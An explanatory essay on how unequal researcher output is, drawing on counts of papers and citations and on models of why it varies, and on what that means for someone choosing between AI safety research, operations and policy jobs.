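# Unequal research productivity and the choice between AI safety roles

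## The choice and the terms it turns on

AI safety is the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them. People enter the field through quite different jobs, and many of them could do more than one. Ruth, for example, would probably be an average technical safety researcher, but she would probably be among the best in operations or policy. She believes the research job matters more, and she has to decide whether that outweighs being better at the other jobs.

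AI safety researchers pick questions about how AI systems behave or might fail, then design experiments or arguments to answer them. Empirical research teams work directly with machine-learning models to find risks and develop ways to reduce them, according to the *AI safety technical research career review* from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want to do good through their careers. Engineers build the software for this work. Many contributors to empirical research are engineers, so the line between the two jobs is blurry. Policy staff work out what governments and companies should require of AI developers, and analyse bills and brief officials to get those requirements adopted. Operations staff handle the hiring, money and logistics that the other roles depend on. In May 2026, an AI safety job board's *Jobs* page listed openings for a research program coordinator at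 Constellation, a research centre in the San Francisco Bay Area, and an executive operations assistant at FAR AI, a research organisation.

The career review raises a small version of Ruth's problem. It says that leading research is probably higher-impact in general than contributing to it, but that a person's impact in any of these technical roles will probably depend mainly on how well the role suits them.

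### Role importance and personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, an article from a series that the organisation stopped updating in 2023, combines the two considerations in one product:

impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

The first factor is role importance, the value that the average person in the role produces. Personal fit is the output a person can expect to have in the job over the long term, divided by the average output of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 3 produces three times as much as the average holder of the job. The factors multiply because role importance determines the value of each unit of output and fit determines how many units a person produces, so someone who is bad at a very important job produces little value in it.

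The article gives the example of a person who expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, B can be the better choice even when A is up to twice as impactful on average.

The newer career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, describes fit as performance relative to the typical person in the field. Where output is very unequal, this is a lower standard than the average, because a few very productive people pull the average up. Fit also depends on who else is likely to take the job. Ruth may be the best organiser she knows, but the other people likely to take an operations job are presumably good organisers too.

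The formula also assumes that twice the output does twice the good, which nobody has established. Daniel and Todd list this among the open questions in their 2021 literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?* They raise the extreme possibility that in young research fields without settled methods, perhaps including parts of AI safety, a person's work has no impact unless her performance clears some threshold. An average researcher might then contribute close to nothing. Operations work could instead have a ceiling, where better performance may add little once payroll runs and visas arrive on time. The formula also fits poorly with work that does harm, because the ratio makes sense only if output is positive.

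### Turning a rank into a number

Ruth knows roughly where she would rank in each job, but the formula uses a ratio. The ratio that corresponds to a high rank depends on how unequal output is in that job.

A distribution of output is heavy-tailed when a small top group holds a large share of the total. Mathematicians usually treat this as a yes-or-no property that depends on whether the upper end thins out more slowly than that of an exponential curve. Daniel and Todd advise against using it that way. Among the heavy-tailed measures of performance they collected, the top 1% of people accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total, compared with 3.7% under an ordinary bell curve for jobs such as cook. Someone choosing a role therefore learns little from the label alone. The top share, meaning the fraction of all output that comes from the top 10% or top 1% of people, is the better measure.

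Much of the literature describes unequal output with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail and whose logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape tends to arise when many small independent influences multiply, because their logarithms add, and the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve. A single number, the spread (σ), describes how unequal such a distribution is. It is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, so doubling everybody's output leaves it unchanged.

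The top share follows from σ alone. Lu, Ding and Zhao (2025), in *Alternative statistical inference for the first normalized incomplete moment*, give the share of a log-normal total that lies below any cut-off. Counting people by their output instead of by heads gives the same bell curve of logarithms, moved up by σ standard deviations. Subtracting the share below the cut-off from the whole leaves

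share of the top q = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is the point where the top group begins, in standard deviations above the middle (2.33 for the top 1%, 1.28 for the top 10%), and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Inoue, Ghosh and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring social inequality with quantitative methodology*, reach an equivalent result using the Lorenz curve, a graph that shows what share of all income goes to, say, the poorest half of a population.

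| Spread (σ) | Going up one standard deviation multiplies output by | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 22% | 3.4% |
| 0.87 | 2.4 | 34% | 7.3% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 59% | 20% |

The distributions in all four rows are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, though in the first row the top 1% hold less than 2% of the total. A spread of 0.87 roughly reproduces the shares Daniel and Todd give for career citations among long-serving scientists.

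The last column can also be read as a table of personal fit. If 1% of people produce 7.3% of the output, their average output is 7.3 times the overall average. The same calculation can be used to check the example of options A and B. For the top 30% to average twice the overall output per person, σ has to be about 0.78. If σ is 0.2, they average only 1.24 times as much, and option B loses most of its appeal.

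By the same arithmetic, average output at σ = 0.87 is 1.46 times the median, and about two-thirds of people are below average. If by "average researcher" Ruth means the median researcher, her fit for research is 0.68 at σ = 0.87 and 0.32 at σ = 1.5.

The main alternative to the log-normal is the power law, in which the number of people above a level falls as a fixed power of that level. With a power of 2, for instance, doubling the level of output cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in data. Inoue and colleagues' formula for a power law with a power of 1.5 gives the top 1% about 22% of the total, close to the last row of the table. The distributions differ more at the extreme, where the top one in ten thousand people produce 4.6% of the total under the power law and 1.3% under the log-normal.

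Small errors in the power also make a large difference. Daniel and Todd describe an analysis of weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list in which two standard software packages estimated slightly different powers from the same data. One estimate implied that the top 1% of authors in the data held 71% of all the weeks, and the other implied 46%. For Ruth, the choice of curve matters less than the size of σ, because AI safety is too small a field to have many one-in-ten-thousand people.

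### Past output and predicted output

Records of how much each person published or sold describe past output. Ruth has to choose before she has produced anything, so the fit she puts into the formula is a forecast. The figures in the table apply to her only to the extent that someone could have identified the top 1% in advance.

Outcomes can be extremely unequal even when nobody can predict who will do best. Lottery winnings are an example, since everyone who holds one ticket has the same expected winnings. Daniel and Todd use this example and add a less obvious one. Suppose performance equals intelligence times luck, where intelligence is measurable and bell-shaped, while luck is log-normal and nobody can measure it. Performance is then heavy-tailed, and intelligence does predict it. But a person's expected performance, given their intelligence, is that intelligence times average luck, so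 the forecasts follow the bell curve of intelligence and contain no extreme values. Finding a trait that correlates with success therefore doesn't show that anyone can identify the tenfold performers in advance.

The spread in output that a forecast can predict depends on the forecast's validity (r), its correlation with actual performance. In a simple log-normal model where r is the correlation with the logarithm of output, predicted output has a spread of r × σ. 80,000 Hours reports a meta-analysis of employers' selection tests in which structured interviews did best, correlating at 0.42 with job performance. With r at 0.4, a spread of 0.87 shrinks to 0.35. The people in the top 1% by forecast then produce 2.4 times the average, compared with 7.3 times for the people who turn out to be the top 1%. This is only an illustration, because the tests in the meta-analysis predict performance over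 the next couple of years in all kinds of jobs, and a whole research career may well be harder to predict.

Forecasts can be more heavy-tailed than that. Daniel and Todd imagine performance as the product of a hundred independent factors, half of them measurable. Forecasts based on the measurable half are also heavy-tailed, because that half is a product of fifty factors. If all hundred factors vary equally, the forecasts keep about 71% of the full spread. Their best guess is that heavy-tailed predicted performance is widespread in complex work, though they call this debatable and say the review left them slightly less confident of it than before.

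### Other people and other roles

Studies of unequal output mostly compare different people doing the same job, while Ruth is comparing two jobs that the same person could do. Large differences between people don't necessarily mean large differences between the two jobs.

Suppose a friend of Ruth's would be in the top 1% as a researcher and also in the top 1% in operations, with a spread of 0.87 in both. Her fit is 7.3 in both roles, so it cancels out of the comparison, and by the formula she should take the more important job, however heavy the tails are. Unequal output favours the less important role only for people whose fit is higher there. The chooser therefore needs to know the cross-role correlation (ρ), which is how closely a person's standing in one role tracks the standing they would have in the other. If ρ is close to 1, people like Ruth are rare.

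Fit also compares a person with rivals, and it can mislead when people divide work between them. The topic page *Personal fit* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes fit as a measure of absolute advantage. It adds that once people can coordinate, comparative advantage becomes relevant, and a person may do more for the group in a job that suits her less. Suppose Ruth has a fit of 3 for operations and 1 for research, a colleague has 5 and 1, and the group needs one person in each job. Ruth should do the research, because the group gets the same research from either of them and more operations work from the colleague.

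If she is choosing alone, she most needs to know the spread in operations or policy, which studies of scientists cannot tell her. She expects to be average at research, and an average researcher has a fit of 1 whether the spread among researchers is 0.2 or 1.5. Leaving aside forecasting errors, if the spread in operations or policy is 0.2, a place in the top 1% gives her a fit of about 1.7. This is also her break-even ratio, the number of times more important the research job must be before it beats the job she is better at. If the spread is 0.87, the ratio is 7.3. Evidence that a few scientists far outproduce the rest instead helps someone who would be outstanding at research and is wondering whether to leave it for a role that seems more important.

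## How unequal scientific output is by counts of papers and citations

The oldest evidence on how far the best researchers outproduce the rest comes from counting publications. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries for each name under the letters A and B in the name index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) gives his data in full. He counted 22,934 entries for 6,891 names, an average of 3.3 each. Almost 58% of the names had a single entry, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346 entries, 1.5% of the total.

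### Lotka's rule and Price's law

Lotka summarized the pattern as an inverse-square rule, in which the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, 25 have two, 11 have three and 6 have four. The rule implies that about 61% of all authors have exactly one paper. Lotka found nearly the same pattern in a historical table of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, so minor papers alone don't explain it.

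The 2 in n² is the Lotka exponent, and a higher exponent means that very productive authors are rarer. This exponent applies to the number of people with exactly n papers. A power law for the number of people above a given level has an exponent one lower, so Lotka's 2 corresponds to 1.

Under Lotka's rule, the share of papers held by the top 10% of authors depends on the largest number of papers any author has. Authors with n papers are 1/n² as numerous as authors with one, so as a group they contribute 1/n as many papers. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so raising the maximum keeps adding to the top authors' share. If nobody has more than 30 papers, the top 10% hold about 44% of the total. If the maximum is 346, as in Lotka's data, they hold about 63%.

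Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a square-root law in 1963, under which half of all papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, 10% would write half the papers, but in a field of 10,000 only 1% would, so the law implies that output is more unequal in larger fields. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015) state in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* that Price's law follows from Lotka's rule.

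### Counts of AI authors

Both rules do badly on AI papers. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) covers 9,734 papers on artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2017. Of the 23,460 authors, 81% had one paper. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were 15 with two and between 4 and 5 with three. The largest gap between the observed distribution and the one predicted by the inverse-square rule was 20 percentage points, while the researchers' test allowed less than 2. An exponent of 2.84 reduced the gap to below 1 point. The researchers nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the inverse-square rule holds, contrary to their test result.

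In one set of counts, the top 10% of authors had about 27% of all authorships (one authorship is one name on one paper), and the top 1% had 6% or 7%. By Price's law, the 153 most prolific authors should have produced half the papers, but they had about 5% of the authorships.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the nearest thing to a count for AI safety. It covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 22% had two or more papers, compared with 39% under the inverse-square rule. If their paper counts follow a power law at all, the exponent is about 2.7, close to the figure for AI as a whole. The dataset excludes preprints, so a safety researcher who rarely submits to conferences may appear once or not at all.

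Repeat rates are also low partly because some authors have had little time to publish again. Someone who entered the field in 2024 has had little chance to publish a second conference paper. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers mathematics manuscripts that made substantive use of AI between March and August 2026, and 83.6% of the 2,764 authors appear only once. Output was more concentrated over the whole period than within any single month except May, presumably because regular contributors need time to accumulate more papers than occasional ones. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) covers a single conference over a much longer period. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were 21 with two and 8 with three, which is not far from Lotka's numbers.

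The measured exponent also depends on how broad the search is. Ahmad and colleagues mention a 1979 study of computer science that found an exponent of 3, and another from the same year that argued for Lotka's 2 when the data come from a large collection of journals. A narrow collection includes only one or two papers by people who have published many elsewhere, so it makes authors look more equally productive than they are.

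### Researchers with long careers

Many people who publish one paper leave academia after their PhD, so an established researcher's colleagues are a more select group than everyone who has published. Daniel and Todd draw on a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues, whose sample is closer to that group. It includes 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. The first two rows of the table come from a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to these careers, in which ability, number of papers and luck determine citations.

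| What is counted, and for whom | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% | 3.8 |
| Citations, the same physicists | 34% | 7.2% | 7.5 |
| Papers, mathematicians with at least 133 publications | 20% | 4.0% | 3.3 |
| Papers in *Nature*, credit split among co-authors, for authors with the equivalent of at least one sole-authored paper | 38% | 14% | 9.5 |
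| Citations to papers in *Nature*, credit split among co-authors, for authors with roughly above-average citations | 51% | 26% | 16 |

The physicists are surprisingly equal in the number of papers they write. The top 1% write 4.0 times the average, which corresponds to a spread (σ) of about 0.57 and is hardly more than the 3.7 times that a bell curve gives for the best cooks. The spread for citations is larger, at 0.87, because a physicist's total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the citations per paper, and both vary. An outstanding physicist therefore has a fit of about 4 if papers measure the value of the work, and about 7 if citations do.

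Neither figure applies directly to someone taking a first research job. Sinatra and colleagues required a 20-year career, which excluded everyone who tried research and gave up. Some new hires will also give up, so new hires' eventual output probably varies more than that of the scientists they studied.

The *Nature* rows look far more unequal, but they describe different people. They rest on data from Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists*, who followed careers within six prominent journals. For each paper they divided its citations by the average for papers that the same journal published in the same year, and split the result equally among the co-authors. An author's citation share is the sum over all their papers in the journal. The 26% is Daniel and Todd's calculation from the exponent that Petersen and colleagues estimated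 for *Nature*, 2.42, which corresponds to a power of 1.42:

share of the top q = q^(1 − 1/1.42)

With q at 1%, this gives 26%. But Petersen and colleagues estimated the exponent only from authors with a citation share above 1, roughly a tenth of the *Nature* authors in the data. The top 1% of that tenth are about one in a thousand of all the authors. The distribution among all the authors is even more unequal, because most have a citation share far below 1. A rough calculation from the average citation share, 0.46, gives the top 1% of all authors between 30% and 40% of the total.

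Daniel and Todd warn against comparing rows that describe different populations. They suspect that output tends to be more unequal in more heavily selected groups, though they don't know how generally this is true.

### Who gets the credit

Lotka credited a joint paper only to its senior author. He noted that totals like Abderhalden's were not the work of one person. Ahmad and colleagues gave every author full credit, while Petersen and colleagues divided it among the authors. A researcher who has contributed to 20 papers, each with ten authors, has 20 papers with full credit and 2 with divided credit. Lotka would not have counted her at all if she was never the senior author.

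In fields with large teams, the choice between full and divided credit can outweigh every other factor. Mingers and Leydesdorff cite the 2012 paper that announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, which had 2,932 authors and over 4,000 citations. Each author gains over 4,000 citations from that paper with full credit, but only one or two if credit is divided equally. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that equal division also takes credit from whoever did most of the work and gives it to those who did least.

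Measured inequality can also depend on how papers are matched to people. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a survey of research on training drones' AI models without pooling their data, counted the same literature in two ways. Counting by name gave an exponent of 2.33 and a maximum of 41 papers per author, while counting by a database's author identifiers gave 3.15 and a maximum of 18. The names had merged different people, with up to 24 identifiers under one name. Petersen and colleagues also counted by surname and initials. They expected the resulting errors to be negligible in such a large data set, but the drone survey suggests that merged names can make the tail look considerably heavier.

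### Whether the top 10% make half the contributions

According to a rule of thumb that 80,000 Hours repeats in its career guide, the top 10% of people in a field make about half the contributions, and the most productive person produces about 100 times as much as the least productive.

The top 10% of scientists could account for half of scientific output, but that estimate is high. Lotka's rule gives them 44% to 63% of papers, depending on where the list stops. Among the select group of *Nature* authors, the top 10% have 51% of citation shares. The figure for the AI authors is 27%. Among the long-career physicists, the top 10% have 24% of papers and 34% of citations.

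The difference matters to someone choosing a role. If the top 10% make half the contributions, their average fit is 5, and on a log-normal curve the spread is 1.28. By the physicists' papers, their average fit is only 2.4. A researcher in that group who would be average in another role should therefore switch once the other role is 2.4 times as important on one estimate, but only at 5 times on the other. (Both numbers assume that she already knows she belongs to the top 10%.)

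The hundredfold gap is much less useful, because the gap between the best and the worst grows with the number of people compared. With a spread of 0.57, the best of 100 people typically produces about 18 times as much as the worst. Among 10,000 people with the same spread, the best typically produces more than 80 times as much. Publication records also leave out anyone who published nothing, so the least productive author in them usually has one paper. Measured this way, Lotka's most productive chemist published 346 times as much as the least productive. The worst performer's output also has almost no bearing on anyone's personal fit.

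### Choosing a curve

Part of the gap between the 26% for *Nature* and the 7.2% for the physicists may arise because the first figure is based on a power law and the second on a log-normal. Power laws are hard to identify, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman explained in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). Very few people are in the tail, so the counts there fluctuate widely, and it is hard to tell where the power law is supposed to start.

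The traditional method is to plot the number of authors against the number of papers, with logarithms on both axes. A power law then appears as a straight line whose slope is minus the exponent. A log-normal appears as a curve that bends downwards. At output x its slope is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

where μ is the average of the logarithm of output. Over a tenfold increase in output, the slope steepens by 2.3/σ². With σ at 0.87 this is a change of 3, which is easy to see. With σ at 2 it is less than 0.6, and a few stray points in a thin tail can hide it. So the two curves are hardest to tell apart when output is very unequal, which is also when the choice makes most difference to the extremes.

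Lotka fitted his line in this way and stopped at 30 papers because the higher counts fluctuated too much. Bensman and Smolinsky calculate that this cut removed 91% of the range and a sixth of all the entries. The remaining data fit a straight line with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Clauset and colleagues considered this kind of evidence unreliable. The drone survey unintentionally demonstrates the problem, because the line fits its counts almost equally well before and after merged names are corrected (R² of 0.998 and 0.996), although the exponent changes from 2.33 to 3.15.

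Petersen and colleagues used a better method, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, but they still had to choose where the tail begins. They describe paper counts with a log-normal for most authors and a power law for about the top 8%. According to Daniel and Todd, Sinatra and colleagues didn't compare their log-normal with other heavy-tailed curves. Daniel and Todd have little confidence in the exact shape of any of these distributions.

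### Citations and the worth of the work

Citation counts can easily exaggerate differences in papers' worth, and fitting a better curve to them wouldn't fix that. A writer who needs one reference for a point often picks the one everybody else uses, so a paper that is slightly better than its rival, or came out slightly earlier, can collect most of the citations. Mingers and Leydesdorff list influences on citations other than quality, including the reputation of the journal, author and institution, the language, the country, and whether the paper is a review. They also describe a study of 600 papers that six management science journals published in 1990. Fourteen years later, between 5% and 22% of the papers had no citations, depending on the journal. The uncited papers had all been through peer review, so it seems unlikely that they were worthless, though one researcher has argued that an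 uncited paper must at least be disconnected from its field.

The number also depends on where one looks it up. Mingers and Leydesdorff found that one of them had an h-index of 21 in one search of the Web of Science database and 48 in Google Scholar. The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. It compresses large differences, because an index of h requires at least h² citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a median of around 10 in five areas of AI, with only a few researchers at 50 or more. An index of 10 takes at least 100 citations and an index of 50 at least 2,500, so a fivefold difference in the index can reflect a 25-fold difference in citations. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had about 115,000 citations, most of them to one book, but his h-index was 64, too low for a list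 of 382 researchers who had reached 100.

Paper counts can err in the other direction, because a landmark result counts the same as a routine one. In the *Physical Review Letters* data of Petersen and colleagues, an author listed as S. Weinberg has 313 citation shares from 49 papers, more than 400 times the journal's average. J. I. Cirac has about twice as many papers (97) but just over a fifth as many citation shares (67). In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the third-highest author by citation shares has only one article.

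In AI safety, a paper's worth also depends on whether developers or governments change what they do because of it. A technique that one large laboratory quietly adopts may do more good than a benchmark that hundreds of papers cite.

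## Models of why output is unequal

Publication records show how unequal researchers' output is, but not why. The cause matters to anyone choosing a role. Ruth can try to work out beforehand where she would stand if the most productive researchers owe their lead to abilities they already had, but not if they owe it to an early paper that happened to attract attention. Four mechanisms could produce the inequality, and several probably operate at once.

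### Multiplied abilities

Some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider gap than people show in simple acts such as running a mile. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, traced the gap to the number of things a researcher has to get right. Shockley, a physicist who shared the Nobel prize for the transistor, treated a published paper as the result of eight steps:

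1. finding a good problem
2. working on it
3. seeing that a result is worth having
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing well enough
6. learning from criticism
7. sending the paper to a journal
8. making the changes the journal asks for

A researcher must succeed at every step to publish a paper, so her publication rate is proportional to the product of her chances at each step. If the average researcher has a 50% chance at each of the eight steps, one in 256 of her ideas becomes a paper. A colleague with a 60% chance at each step publishes one idea in 60, or 4.3 times as many. In Shockley's own example, a researcher with 1.5 times the average chance at each step publishes about 25 times as much.

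One bad step can cancel most of this advantage. Someone whose chance of success is 50% above average at seven steps but a tenth of the average at the eighth produces only 1.7 times the average output. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multi-step processes, similarly argues that once several steps work well, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. A blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, notes that two of the eight steps are mostly about coping with rejection, which few academics would list among the talents of a great scientist. Readers of the post objected that a collaborator can cover a weak step. That seems right, so the model fits lone researchers better than teams.

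Shockley's data came from large laboratories in government, industry and universities. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical one. More than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small group wrote a large part of the papers. Shockley found that publication rates were roughly log-normal. (A log-normal curve contains no zeros. It can fit such a laboratory only if the people without papers were working at a rate too low to yield one in four years.)

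Shockley inferred from this shape that the logarithm of output reflects a "fundamental mental attribute". That doesn't follow, because other factors that multiply output, such as equipment, funding and the choice of supervisor, give the same shape. It can even arise among identical people. Suppose everyone starts at the same rate of output, and each year a coin toss either multiplies a person's rate by 1.2 or divides it by 1.2. After 20 years the rates are close to log-normal with a spread (σ) of 0.82, and the top 1% produce 6.5% of the total. Shockley's second explanation was that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can hold in mind at once. If an invention requires combining four ideas, someone who can hold five has 5 combinations to try and someone who can hold seven has 35. Daniel and Todd point out that he labelled this part of the paper as speculation in its heading.

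Multiplying abilities together also creates less inequality than people tend to assume. If output is the product of two independent abilities, each following a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (the usual scale for IQ), the top 1% produce only about 1.6% of the total. With eight such abilities, they produce about 3%, still below the 4.0% of papers that the top 1% of long-career physicists write. Reaching the physicists' figure for citations, 7.2%, would take more than 30 such abilities.

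If each pair of the eight abilities correlates at 0.5, so that people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, the spread rises from 0.43 to about 0.9 and the top 1% produce nearly 8% of the total. Such a correlation is plausible for mental work, since people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. But it weakens the case for choosing a role by fit, because a general ability that makes someone outstanding at research probably helps her in policy and engineering too.

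Abilities may add rather than multiply. If they add, a 50% edge in all eight abilities gives 1.5 times the output instead of 25 times. Psychologists have compared the two models for job performance, and Daniel and Todd cite an analysis of four data sets and a later meta-analysis that both favour addition. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary jobs, so it is weaker evidence about research.

### One failure that ruins the whole

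The economist Michael Kremer applied multiplication to teams in 1993. His O-ring model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, different people do the many tasks a product requires, and a mistake in any one task can make the product worthless.

Suppose a project has two tasks and fails if there is a serious mistake in either, and four people are available for two projects. Two of them do a task without a serious mistake 90% of the time, and the other two 60% of the time. If the two reliable people work together, one project has an 81% chance of success and the other 36%, for an expected 1.17 successes. If each reliable person works with an unreliable one, both projects have a 54% chance, for an expected 1.08. Total output is higher when the best people work together, so Kremer expected them to gather in the same few firms.

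Replacing an unreliable person with a reliable one raises the chance of success by 27 percentage points if the colleague is reliable and 18 if she isn't. In both cases, success becomes 1.5 times as likely. In the formula for choosing a role, good colleagues therefore raise the importance of the job but don't change personal fit. Fit is also limited here, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. If the people likely to take a job already get it right 95% of the time, even a flawless candidate has a fit of only 1.05.

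### Cumulative advantage

People who start out equal can also end up with very unequal records. A scientist whose early paper attracts notice gets a better post, more money and more students, which help her write more papers. Readers also give more attention to a paper by someone they have heard of. The sociologist Robert Merton described this process in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse about giving more to those who already have.

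In a simple model, two equally able researchers compete for a series of grants. Each starts with one point and gains another with every grant, and the chance of winning the next grant is proportional to points. Each has an even chance of winning the first grant. The winner then has two points against one, so she has a two-thirds chance of winning the second. After many grants, every split between the two is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of them has won more than three times as many grants as the other.

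With many equal researchers and an average of 30 papers each, the same rule gives the top 10% about 33% of the papers and the top 1% about 5.6%. If each paper went to a random researcher regardless of past success, the figures would be 13% and 1.5%. Among the long-career physicists, the top 10% have 34% of citations and the top 1% have 7.2%. A population with no differences in ability could therefore come close to the inequality in the citation data. In 1976 Price, who proposed the square-root law, showed that the process produces a distribution with a power-law tail if newcomers keep entering.

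We can't tell this explanation from the previous one by looking at the final distribution of output, but we might by looking at how the distribution changes over time. If fixed abilities explained all of the inequality, inequality in yearly output would stay about the same as a group of scientists aged, whereas with cumulative advantage it should grow. In 1974, Paul Allison and John Stewart compared scientists at different career stages and found more inequality among the older ones. This supports cumulative advantage, though not decisively, because the older scientists had started out in a different period, and people's motivation may diverge with age for other reasons. Experiments that give some people an early success at random test the idea more directly.

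Under pure cumulative advantage, no one can predict the winners at the outset, so every researcher has an expected fit of 1 and Ruth should take the more important job. A head start changes this in proportion to its size. In the grant example, someone who starts with two points against her rival's one can expect two-thirds of the grants in the long run, which is the same two-to-one ratio she started with. More generally, Daniel and Todd say that self-reinforcing success makes forecasts more heavy-tailed only if each extra bit of the initial trait helps more than the last. That could happen in a career with several selective stages, where a slightly better degree leads to a much better first job.

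### Superstar markets

Small differences in quality can bring large differences in reward. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 that this happens when one person can serve a whole market at little extra cost and a second-best product is a poor substitute. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so most listeners can buy the one they like best, and a singer who is slightly better than her rival may get nearly all the sales.

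Research methods are also easy to copy. Suppose 100 AI developers need a way to detect deceptive answers from their models. Method A catches 90% of them and method B catches 91%, at the same cost, so all 100 developers adopt B. Measured by adoption or citations, B's inventor produced all of the output. But without B, the developers would have used A and caught one percentage point fewer of the deceptive answers. If AI safety research works like this, citation counts greatly exaggerate how much the world would lose without the field's leading researchers.

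Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in 2008. They estimated that if the 250th-largest firm could have the best chief executive for a year, its market value would rise by only 0.016%. At a firm worth $100 billion, that is still $16 million, enough to explain why large firms pay several times as much for slightly better people. Most of that gain comes from the firm's size, which the formula counts under role importance. Similarly, slightly better advice from a policy adviser could make a large difference in a ministry drafting a national AI law, but the same adviser would achieve much less in an office with no influence on the law.

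High pay in a superstar market can overstate a person's contribution, but pay in research laboratories seems to understate how much the best researchers contribute. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* reports Shockley's observation that the best researcher in a laboratory typically earned 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing about ten times as much.

### A personal factor multiplied by luck

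These four mechanisms show what could happen. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, instead estimated from real careers how much of the inequality belongs to the person. Their Q model gives the number of citations a paper has ten years after publication:

c = Q × p

Each scientist has a Q, which stays the same throughout her career. The other factor, p, is the potential of the project. Sinatra and colleagues call p luck because each paper's p is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. A scientist with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations from a given project as a scientist with a Q of 1. A scientist's total citations over her career are her Q multiplied by the sum of p over all her papers.

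They fitted the model to the long-career physicists, assuming that Q, p and the number of papers are all log-normal. The spreads in the table follow from their estimates, and Daniel and Todd calculated the top shares.

| Factor | Spread (σ) | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, from paper to paper | 0.96 | 8.7% |
| Number of papers, from scientist to scientist | 0.57 | 4.0% |
| Q, from scientist to scientist | 0.46 | 3.1% |

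Luck explains most of the variation in citations between individual papers. The logarithm of a paper's citations is log Q plus log p, so the variances (the squares of the spreads) add up, and luck accounts for 0.93 of a total of 1.14, or 82%. Over a career, lucky and unlucky papers offset each other. The typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, and averaging over them reduces luck's contribution to the variance from 0.93 to about 0.05. Differences in Q and in the number of papers together contribute 0.72, so luck explains less than a tenth of the variation in career totals.

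A physicist whose Q is one standard deviation above the middle is 2.5 times as good as one whose Q is one standard deviation below it. If each publishes one paper, the better physicist's paper gets more citations only 75% of the time. If each publishes 28, the better physicist gets more citations in total more than 99% of the time.

Based on the fitted numbers, the number of papers seems to explain slightly more of the difference in total citations than Q does, although Daniel and Todd conclude that Q is the main reason. Productive physicists also tend to have a higher Q (the correlation is about 0.34). If we split this overlap equally between the two factors, the number of papers accounts for 0.42 of the 0.72 and Q for 0.30.

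Sinatra and colleagues compared the Q model with one that has no personal factor. In the simpler model, every paper's citations come from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write, and prolific ones have the best-cited papers because they have more chances. This model didn't reproduce how citations to a scientist's best paper rise with the number of papers she writes. It also failed to predict that the papers with very high citation counts came from people whose other papers did well too. The Q model matched both patterns closely. The personal differences can be large. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

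Q was also stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, and in 95% of cases the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. This is evidence against one form of cumulative advantage, in which each success brings more citations to the papers that follow. But the physicists with the most successful papers increased their yearly output almost threefold over their careers, while the others increased theirs only modestly. Early success may therefore increase the number of papers a scientist writes, by bringing money and students.

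A stable Q could reflect something other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues say the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected the scientist's education, institution, gender or subfield, and their checks found no simple source for it. A reputation acquired before the first papers in the data would also look like a high Q, as would a career spent in a field where everyone cites a lot. Someone whose Q comes from her laboratory may lose it when she leaves.

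*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) challenges the personal factor. It starts from a model in which a scientist picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. A paper that appears in 20 reference lists is then about 20 times as likely to be copied as a paper in one list, so popular papers become more popular whatever their quality. The paper acknowledges that the original version of this model contradicts the physics data, but argues that an upgraded version could explain the findings without differences in talent. If so, the comparison with a model without personal differences ruled out only one simple form of luck.

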